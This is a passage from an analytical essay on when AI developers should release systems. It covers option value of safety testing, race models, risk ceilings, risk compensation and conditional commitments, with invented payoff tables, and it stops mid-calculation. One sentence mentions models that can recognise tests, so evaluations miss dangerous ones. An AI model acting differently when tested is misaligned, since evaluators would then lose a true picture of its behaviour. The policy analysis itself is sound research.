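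Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system is ready, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to give up some of its lead to pause, because such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so the pause would have to be short.

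Critics mostly object to what *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that the paper considers only people alive today, and mainly their well-being, even though many of them care about what happens after they die. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. In the comments on the paper, one reader says that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes, and another says that a failed launch could leave people worse off than dead. A third asks why the main analysis doesn't include medical research that might lengthen lives without superintelligence.

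Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the restriction to existing people as a complete view, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. Another commenter defended the restriction by arguing that most people act as if they care mainly about the living. That may be true of everyday choices, but it doesn't show that people would be indifferent to human extinction.

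Counting future people strengthens the case for waiting a few months, because they would lose very little from a short delay but would never exist if humanity went extinct. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this point of view if they made extinction less likely.

The last column below uses the same formulas to calculate the bar for a three-month delay, after which the world gets the same benefits.

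| Model | Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is never | Highest acceptable added risk if the alternative is a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, coefficient 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | 0.05 points |
| Jones, coefficient 2, 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | 0.16 points |
| Bostrom, basic model | 97% | 0.6 points |

The acceptable added risk falls sharply because a delay gives up only three months of the benefits. An added risk of 1.45 points is too high under all three models. An added risk of 0.3 points is too high under both of Jones's models but acceptable under Bostrom's. These limits apply to a catastrophe that kills everyone. They assume that the whole benefit of advanced AI depends on this one system, so they should be even lower if a rival would soon provide much of the same benefit.

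### The value of waiting for information

A release can pass the break-even test and still be a mistake if the developer could learn more by waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If a government preserves a forest, it can still decide to log it later, but it can't undo the logging. When better information is coming, keeping both choices open has a value of its own, called *option value*. Likewise, a developer can't recall open weights after releasing them. It can withdraw a system it hosts, but it can't undo the harm the system has already done.

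Suppose the developer's model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model would certainly cause a loss of 1,000. The benefit of release is 10 and the expected loss is 5, so releasing now has a net value of 5. Now suppose a further test would catch 80% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm.

| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
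| Release now | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Test first and release only if the model passes | 9.96 | 1 | 8.96 |

The expected benefit of testing first is slightly below 10 because the test stops the release 0.4% of the time. If the delay does not reduce the benefit, testing first is worth 3.96 units more than releasing now. It remains the better choice unless the delay reduces the benefit by about 40%.

Weaker tests justify shorter delays. If the test caught only half of dangerous models, waiting would be worthwhile only if it destroyed less than about 25% of the benefit. If the test caught a fifth, the limit would be about 10%. False alarms matter less here. If the original test also permanently blocked 5% of sound models, the limit would fall only from 40% to 37%. A developer whose models can recognise tests should therefore worry more about the dangerous models its test would miss than about the sound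 ones it might block.

Testing can also bring a launch forward. When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added safety tests to eight scenarios, expected welfare rose in all of them, and in four the average launch came earlier because good results justified an earlier release. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers act on the results. Waiting for a test would have no option value if the developer would release whatever it found.

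A developer can also learn from releasing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which happens as a technology spreads, from learning by waiting, which happens as time passes. Learning by doing may be the only way to discover some problems, but it risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can take back. Restricted release allows some learning by doing while exposing fewer people to the danger.

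### How fear of being overtaken reduces that value

A rival can reduce the value of waiting. Suppose a three-month delay loses a tenth of the benefit because the system is not in use, and that if the rival releases first, the rest of the benefit disappears and the developer cancels its own release. With the earlier estimate of a 31% chance that the rival releases within three months, waiting is worth about 5.5 units, still more than the 5 from releasing now. With a 41% chance, waiting is worth 4.7 and the developer should release. The biased weighting described earlier raised the estimate by the same 10 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the decision.

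This calculation probably overstates what the public would lose, since the rival's system would provide much of the same benefit. The developer's fear of being overtaken is therefore partly a fear of losing sales, and the value of waiting falls faster for the developer than for the public.

The rival may also be afraid of being overtaken. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). If the first firm to adopt a technology gains a large advantage, each firm has a reason to adopt just before the other. This pushes the adoption date earlier, until adopting first is worth no more than adopting second. Both firms may then adopt well before either would have alone, losing the value of waiting.

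Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of even a very large catastrophe might not stop rivals from racing to deploy. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, the system is 90% likely to be safe, deploying it costs 9 units, and an unsafe system would cause each side a loss of 1,000. Each side then faces an expected catastrophe loss of 100 whether it deploys first or lets the other side do so. Because this loss is the same either way, it doesn't affect the choice, and going first is better whenever the prize is worth more than 10. Yet deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 121. If the prize is worth between 10 and 121, both sides race even though the one that deploys expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

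*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a related result in a different model. Above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

Tan's result assumes that if the developer waits, the rival is certain to deploy with the same chance of disaster. This corresponds to the earlier case in which a rival was certain to release and the developer's own release added no risk. If the rival might wait too, or might use the time to make its system safer, the size of the catastrophe matters again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for states. It allows for a catastrophe worse than losing the race, and finds that a state's best response is then to pause once the risk is high enough.

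Tan also considers a developer that believes its system is safer than the rival's. This belief gives the developer an extra reason to release first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in risk. In the invented example, it would be 1,000 × (4% − 2%), or 20 units, twice the benefit of releasing now. The developers most worried about catastrophe would then have the strongest reason to hurry. But the premium applies only if the developer's release prevents the rival's. A new chatbot rarely stops a competitor from launching its own, so most developers should set the premium close to zero.

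### When the probabilities cannot be trusted

All these calculations need probabilities, and the evidence may be too poor to estimate them. Some decision rules use only the possible outcomes. *Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice in a given situation.

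The table below uses new invented payoffs. The regret columns give the shortfall from the better choice in each row.

| Situation | Release | Hold back | Regret from releasing | Regret from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, slow rival | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Unsound model, slow rival | −100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Sound model, careless rival that wins if the developer holds back | 10 | −120 | 0 | 130 |

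With only the first two situations, both rules favour holding back. Its worst outcome is 0, compared with −100 for releasing, and its largest regret is 7, compared with 100 for releasing.

Adding the careless rival changes the result of both rules from holding back to releasing. The worst outcome is now −120 for holding back and −100 for releasing, and the largest regret is 130 for holding back and 100 for releasing. This holds whether the chance of such a rival is one in two or one in a million, because neither rule uses probabilities.

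An expected-value calculation would give less weight to an unlikely rival. If the three situations had probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, releasing would have an expected value of 0.1 units and holding back 1.5, so the developer should hold back. Someone who wanted to release could avoid that conclusion by refusing to assign probabilities and insisting on planning for the worst.

The table also leaves out an obvious situation, in which the model is unsound and the rival is careless. Suppose releasing then gives −150, because both systems do harm, and holding back gives −120. Maximin now favours holding back again, while minimax regret still favours releasing. Each rule gives a clear answer, but that answer depends on who chose the situations. A developer that uses worst-case rules should therefore ask people who disagree with it to help draw up the list, and include its own failures as well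 as its rival's.

### Fixed ceilings

A fixed ceiling limits the risk without weighing the benefits or the rival's behaviour. Suppose the developer will release only if the chance that its model is unsound is below 1%, and its highest credible estimate is 2%.

| Rule | Slow rival only | Careless rival added | Unsound model with careless rival also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Hold back | Release | Hold back |
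| Minimax regret | Hold back | Release | Release |
| Ceiling of 1%, highest estimate 2% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

The ceiling stays the same however dangerous the rival is. This is its main advantage, because a developer that wants to release can easily exaggerate that danger. But the ceiling would also block some releases that are worthwhile on average. With a slow rival and a 2% chance of an unsound model, releasing would be worth 7.8 units on average and holding back only 2.9, and expected value would favour release whenever that chance was below about 6.5%. The ceiling could also block a release that really would protect people from a worse system.

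Other high-hazard industries accept this drawback. American and European aviation regulators require that any failure that could destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at around one in a billion per flight hour. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living nearby. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as generally intolerable for members of the public. Below that level, companies must still reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

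The British approach, which combines a ceiling on risk with a cost comparison, could suit AI developers. The ceiling protects people who bear the risk without sharing the profits, and the cost comparison stops a developer from treating every release below the ceiling as safe enough. A developer could refuse any release whose absolute risk exceeds a stated limit, then apply the break-even test to the rest.

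A ceiling on added risk is harder for AI developers to apply than for the aviation and nuclear industries. Aircraft engineers can estimate rare failures from long records of how parts behave, whereas an AI developer's risk estimate may be several times too high or too low. A developer's ceiling therefore needs a rule about whose estimate counts and whether the average or the highest credible estimate must fall below it. Regulators also apply their ceilings to every airline or reactor operator, while an AI developer that adopts its own ceiling may lose ground to rivals that don't.

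The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a risk ceiling for every leading AI company. In its example, described in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), outside assessors would limit each company to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. This is very permissive by the standards of other industries. A company at the limit for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. If five companies were at the limit for that year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 45%.

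Even this ceiling may be hard to keep if a rival is close behind. Gan models a leading developer that must keep its monthly risk below roughly this ceiling and reach each level of capability no more than a year later than it would at full speed. In the main scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too risky without further safety work, so the developer has to halve the risk almost six times. At the assumed pace, this takes at least 17 months even if all computing power goes to safety. The developer has 30 months, so it can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. One feasible plan, which needs somewhat higher productivity than that minimum, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how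 productive safety research is.

If safety research turns out to be less productive than that, the developer has to either exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline. It should decide which has priority before a rival gets close, because a ceiling it exceeds whenever a rival catches up offers little protection in a race.

A limit can also change as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator that knows less than the AI company and can't be sure what the company wants. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the company may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. The company can go slower if it privately discovers a danger, but it can't go faster just by claiming to know its system is safe. Their model has one company and no rival, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a race where the regulator can't control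 some competitors.

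## Predicting how rivals respond to a lowered standard

The break-even test takes the rival's behaviour as given. If the rival uses the same test, both companies can apply it correctly and still leave the world in more danger than if both had held back.

Suppose two identical developers each have a system that carries a 2% risk if released now and 0.5% after further safety work. Wrongdoers use the riskiest system available, and each developer releases early if doing so adds less than one percentage point of risk. A developer that is sure the other will hold back expects early release to add 1.5 points, so it holds back too. A developer that thinks the other is 80% likely to release early expects to add only 0.3 points, so it releases. If both think this, both release, and the risk is 2% instead of 0.5%.

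Each developer stops holding back and releases when it thinks the other's chance of releasing early is above one in three, since 1.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 1. The earlier estimate of a 31% chance that the rival releases during the delay is just below that threshold, and the biased estimate of 41% is above it, so a small error by one developer can lead both to release. A developer that visibly lowers its standard also gives its rival a reason to think that waiting is pointless.

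### The race model

A *race model* is a game-theoretic model in which developers trade safety for a better chance of finishing first. The best-known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *m* with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

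The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working system is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's working system is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds another winning. Teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. When *m* is large, capabilities differ widely and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but skimping can decide the race when *m* is small.

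Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so there should be an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find it, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount *d*.

- **Gain:** The team's score rises by *d*. Because capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length *m*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*m*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the gain is *d* × *se*/*m*.
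- **Cost:** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its system is now less likely to work. The cost is *d*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*m* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *m*/(*n* × *e*). Safety can't exceed 1, so the full answer is

equilibrium safety = min(1, *m*/(*n* × *e*))

Under the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, with *m* = *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

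In the two-team equilibrium, each team sets its safety at 0.5 and wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A team that cuts its safety to 0.4 wins 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff falls to 0.238. A team that raises its safety to 0.6 wins only 40.5% of the time, and its expected payoff falls to 0.243. Neither team can do better by changing its own safety level, even though each would get 0.5 if both chose complete safety.

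### What happens when the rival can see the change

The model has all teams choosing at once, but a company's standards are partly public. Suppose one of the two teams commits to a safety level first, and the other sees it and makes its best reply. With the same payoffs, the results are:

| Developer's safety | Rival's best reply | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
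| 0.4 | 0.47 | 57% | 0.226 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 42% | 0.277 |

The rival partly matches the developer's change in safety, whether it is a cut or an increase. If the developer cuts its safety by 0.1, the rival cuts by about a third as much, and the developer ends up worse off than if it had kept its standard. If the developer raises its safety by 0.1, the rival raises its own by 0.06, and the developer gains, but only if the rival believes the commitment. If the rival stays at 0.5 instead, the developer gets 0.243, slightly less than before.

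Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they explain that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave them all better off. They also find that as the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, which agrees with the effect of *n* in the older model. More resources don't always make the race more dangerous, because in a market with few firms the extra resources can go toward more safety work as well as faster development.

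### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. They solved the model for three cases: no team knows any capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows all of them. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *m* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
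| Five teams, *m* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *m* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *m* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak skimps heavily on safety because it will probably lose otherwise. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that capability, so a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1. When every team knows all the capabilities, the outcome depends on the size of the lead. At full enmity, the second team takes no precautions and the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, so a lead of 0.1 means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. With less enmity, the same lead allows more safety, which is why full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge in the last row.

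More teams usually mean more danger, but private knowledge can also reverse this. If *m* = 10 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case in their model where no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish comparisons precise enough to show a lead of a few weeks, and in the model this kind of information increases the risk of disaster.

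That conclusion depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, include luck in their model. A "decisiveness" setting determines how much a small lead matters. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety adds more to the chance of winning. Full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In one simulation the threshold is 6, at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

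Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its satellite programme, which had been moving slowly. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals, unaware of how far it had got, didn't join a race. These cases fit the theory, but one case for each combination of gap and secrecy isn't enough to test it.

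The lead in AI has changed hands several times and many customers use more than one model, so being a few weeks ahead on an ordinary release probably doesn't matter very much. It could matter much more if the first company to automate AI research then pulled away from the others. Published capability scores may therefore make ordinary competition safer but a race to automate AI research more dangerous.

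### Races that last

In the models so far, each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what happens later. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, provided that the risk eventually outweighs the profit from advancing. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on. If firms take long enough to learn that their rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

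This is consistent with the finding that information is dangerous, because that finding concerns knowing who is ahead, which can encourage a close rival to gamble. Knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safer for a firm to stop too. A developer that wants to calm a race should therefore be more willing to reveal what it is holding back than how far ahead it is, although it is hard to prove what it is holding back without revealing something about its lead.

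Faster detection can also do harm, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may wait for confirmation before stopping itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that this can undermine early stopping when the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, and that when that trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Their second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of it. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms went at full speed, safety research advances at half that speed, and getting ahead of it brings a constant yearly chance of disaster. Both firms then do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if that chance is above 10%, the yearly profit growth they would give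 up.

When the risk is low in the model, the only equilibrium among the kinds compared is for both firms to race. When the risk is high, the only one is for both to pace, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until deployment, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds. The results don't depend on goodwill, since the firms care only about their own profits. But a moderate risk to profits can be a terrible risk to the public, and the model doesn't guarantee that firms will slow down in time. It does show that older models are pessimistic partly because they allow each team only one move. Repeated contact also lets firms make conditional promises.

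### When cheaper safety buys more risk

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that companies may use a safety breakthrough to deploy more powerful and riskier systems, which can cancel the benefit. Economists call this *risk compensation*, as when a cyclist with a helmet rides faster. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of the trade-off between safety and performance to examine whether better safety research would solve the problem by making it easier to be careful.

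In a simple example, a developer can release a basic version of its system with a 1% risk of catastrophe or a powerful version with a 4% risk. The powerful version is worth 20 units more, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units. The extra three percentage points of risk add an expected loss of 30 units, which exceeds the 20-unit gain, so the developer chooses the basic version.

| Safety breakthrough | Risk of basic version | Risk of powerful version | Developer's choice | Resulting risk |
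|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | Basic | 1% |
| Halves both risks | 0.5% | 2% | Powerful | 2% |
| Cuts both risks to a fifth | 0.2% | 0.8% | Powerful | 0.8% |

Halving the risk of each version doubles the risk the developer takes, because the developer switches from the basic version to the powerful one. A breakthrough that cut both risks by less than a third would make the world safer, because the developer would keep the basic version. A larger breakthrough leads the developer to switch, so it has to cut the risks by more than a factor of four to leave the world safer than at the start. If the developer had already been releasing the powerful version, either breakthrough would have helped, because there was nothing more powerful to switch to. Competition makes the switch more likely by raising the value of the powerful version.

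The example exaggerates the danger by offering only two versions. If companies could choose from a continuous range, they would usually use part of a safety gain to improve performance and keep the rest. Modeling Cooperation says that a safety improvement can raise total risk in the model only under restrictive assumptions, and that such an increase is highly unlikely in practice.

A reader of *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more basic objection that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers are holding back a lot because of safety. If they are already going at full speed, safety research simply reduces risk. The reader didn't think developers were holding back at the time. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and limited its least restricted models to vetted users, so there is now some restraint to lose.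 Its public release of Fable 5 also depended on filters that blocked risky requests. Better safeguards therefore helped the company release a more capable system, which isn't necessarily bad, since the public also gains from using it.

### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. It finds that the effect of a closer race on danger depends on how hostile the competitors are and how capable the laggard is. The older race model suggests instead that danger is greatest when teams are level. In the newer model, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is not far behind cuts corners because this is its best chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

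A developer's response to a rival should therefore depend on more than the size of the gap. A rival that is far behind may stay careful because hurrying wouldn't help. A rival that is close enough to win by gambling and expects to lose badly otherwise is the most likely to respond to a lowered standard by lowering its own. In the second Fudenberg and Koh model, too, the firm that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader may pause.

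The same reasoning casts doubt on the argument that careful companies should always try to reach the frontier. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) calculate how subsidizing one developer's computing power affects the safety of a race. A large enough subsidy makes the race safer, because the developer can win and still take precautions. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its competitors often makes the race more dangerous. A careful company that catches up can make the race closer, and its rivals may respond by cutting safety. That risk has to be weighed against any good the company does by example.

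### Copying what works

Companies may copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating their best reply. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race this way using evolutionary game theory, in which more profitable strategies spread through a population. Careful teams pay for precautions and advance at speed 1. Careless teams skip the precautions and advance at a higher speed *v*, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

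In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two careful teams share it equally. Two careless teams also share it equally if they avoid a setback, and they reach it *v* times as fast as careful teams. A careless team racing a careful one wins the whole prize. Both teams are better off being careful if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*v*. But carelessness tends to spread unless that chance is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), because a careless team gains so much when it races a careful one. With *v* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the chance of a setback is between the two thresholds, teams tend to end up careless, although all would do better if all were careful.

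Han and colleagues find that carelessness is better for the teams as a group below the lower threshold, and that in longer races society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, so they don't conclude that every race needs regulation. This is plausible for ordinary innovation, where a failure hurts mainly the company responsible, but much less plausible for a catastrophe that falls on outsiders, because the calculation doesn't count harm to them.

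### Experiments with people and AI models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar game on 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs. In each round, players chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race ended at a random point after at least five rounds, and the player in front won a large prize. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds they had played unsafely. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

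The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum of 90% didn't play noticeably more safely than people facing 60%, and attitudes to risk didn't predict who would cut corners. In further analysis, the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

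The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Falling behind had a barely statistically significant effect in one version of the analysis and no significant effect in another. The researchers warn that these patterns don't prove one move caused the next. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself increases risk-taking. It does support the assumption that people tend to match a rival's carelessness. Company boards have more time, more advice and more to lose than online volunteers, and may respond differently.

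Simulations with AI models are so far poor evidence of how a company would behave. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and a version with up to five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and models that chose unsafe development about equally often could respond very differently to their opponents. Many models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected payoff.

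### What happened in banking

Economists have studied for decades whether competition makes banks take more risk. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley looked at large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, as governments removed rules that had protected them from competitors. Deposit insurance gave most depositors little reason to worry about a bank's risks. A protected bank still had a reason to limit them, because it would lose its valuable charter, the licence to operate, if it failed. Keeley argued that competition made charters less valuable and so encouraged risk. He found that banks with more market power held more capital against losses and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that investors thought them safer.

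Later studies reached different conclusions. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan found in 1998 that loan losses fell after American states let banks open branches more freely, perhaps because better-run banks took business from worse ones. In 2005 John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out that banks with little competition charge higher interest, which can lead their borrowers to take on riskier projects. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two effects in 2010 and predicted that bank risk first falls and then rises as competition increases.

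Data from Spain gave that idea partial support in 2013. Gabriel Jiménez, Jose Lopez and Jesús Saurina found the U-shape when they measured market concentration, but their results for loans were closer to Keeley's when they measured market power directly. Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin re-examined American deregulation in 2017 and concluded that stronger competition substantially increased risk.

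The evidence leans towards Keeley's view for very competitive markets, but it doesn't support a general law that more competitors mean less safety. Charter value probably matters in AI too, because a company with large future profits has much more to lose from a disaster than one that is running out of money. A developer should therefore expect a struggling rival to cut safeguards sooner than a prosperous one. But even prosperous developers may take too much risk, because outsiders would bear most of the harm from an AI catastrophe, just as the insurer bears much of the losses when an insured bank fails.

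Unlike teams in the race models, many banks can prosper at once, so no bank expects to win the whole market. If the same is true of AI, the race models overstate the pressure to lower safety. Suppose coming second is worth 70% as much as winning, so enmity is 0.3 instead of 1. With five teams and *m* = 1, the formula for teams that don't know their capabilities gives a safety level of 0.67 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 33%. With two teams, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

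*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for profits, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Even a company that shares the market comfortably with its rivals may release too early because it bears only a small part of the harm.

### Safety that wins customers and staff

The race models also assume that safety always slows a team down. If precautions helped a developer win, there would be no dilemma. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe. In such a market, the "safety tax", or what a company gives up by making its system safe, can be zero or negative.

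In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose more safety if it attracts customers, even if this only partly offsets the slowdown. If customers drawn by a team's safety record make up for half of the slowdown, the team's score is *c* − *s*/2. The same derivation then gives a safety level of 2*m*/(*n* × *e*), twice as high as before. With *m* = *e* = 1, five teams choose 0.4 instead of 0.2, and two teams choose complete safety.

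Some evidence suggests that companies lose market value when they are careless. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that airlines lost market value after crashes that were their fault, but not after other crashes. Passengers and investors could learn whose fault a crash was because investigators published their findings. AI customers can see if a model makes mistakes in their own work, but they can't easily tell whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

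Customers also have more reason to pay for some kinds of safety than for others. A bank wants its AI system to be reliable and to keep data private. It gains almost nothing from a filter against biological weapons, and may be annoyed if the filter blocks harmless work. Competition for customers should therefore improve protection against accidents much more than protection against misuse or loss of control, where most of the victims would not be the customers.

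Staff may care about those other people even when customers don't. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. One departure doesn't show how much a company gains from a good safety record, and other researchers surely choose employers for pay, computing power or interesting work. But few people have the skills to build frontier systems, so losing even a handful of them could slow a company more than skipping a safeguard would speed it up.

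A developer should predict rivals' responses separately for each safeguard. A rival is unlikely to abandon reliability testing because the developer has, since the rival's own customers would notice. It is more likely to follow if the developer drops a misuse filter that reduces sales and protects people who aren't customers.

### How large a reaction would change the decision

Nobody has measured how strongly AI companies respond to one another's standards, but a developer can calculate how large a rival's reaction would have to be to change its own decision. In the main invented example, with wrongdoers using the riskiest system, releasing now adds 0.3 percentage points of risk if the rival doesn't react, and the limit is one point. The rival has an 80% chance of releasing a system with a 4% risk, so each further point of risk in that system adds 0.8 points to the total. The release therefore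 exceeds the limit if it leads the rival to lower its standard enough to raise its system's risk by 0.7/0.8, or about 0.9 points, to 4.9%.

| Rival's reaction to a release that gives up 1.5 points of safety | Rival's risk | Added risk of releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.3 points |
| Gives up a third as much | 4.5% | 0.7 points |
| Gives up just enough to reach the bar | 4.9% | 1 point |
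| Gives up the same amount | 5.5% | 1.5 points |

The assumption that the rival lowers its standard by a third as much as the developer comes from the two-team race model, where the risks are far higher, so it is only a rough guide. The release still passes on that assumption. If the rival matched the developer's cut, the added risk would be five times the original estimate. The added risk of releasing is also higher if the rival would become more careful when the developer held back. If the rival's risk would fall from 4% to 3.1%, holding back would reduce risk by about one percentage point, even if the rival would not react to a release.

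## Holding back on condition that rivals do the same

A rival may also wait because the developer waits, in which case holding back spares the public two rushed systems instead of one. A developer can try to bring this about with a *conditional commitment*, a promise to hold back or keep a standard provided that others do. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely the others are to join and how much a company gains by releasing while its rival waits.

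### How sure the developer has to be

The payoffs below are invented, and they already include what the developer thinks the dangers will cost it. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| Developer's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Developer releases** | 6 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and releasing is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 4*p*. Holding back is at least as good when

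10*p* ≥ 2 + 4*p*, which means *p* ≥ 1/3

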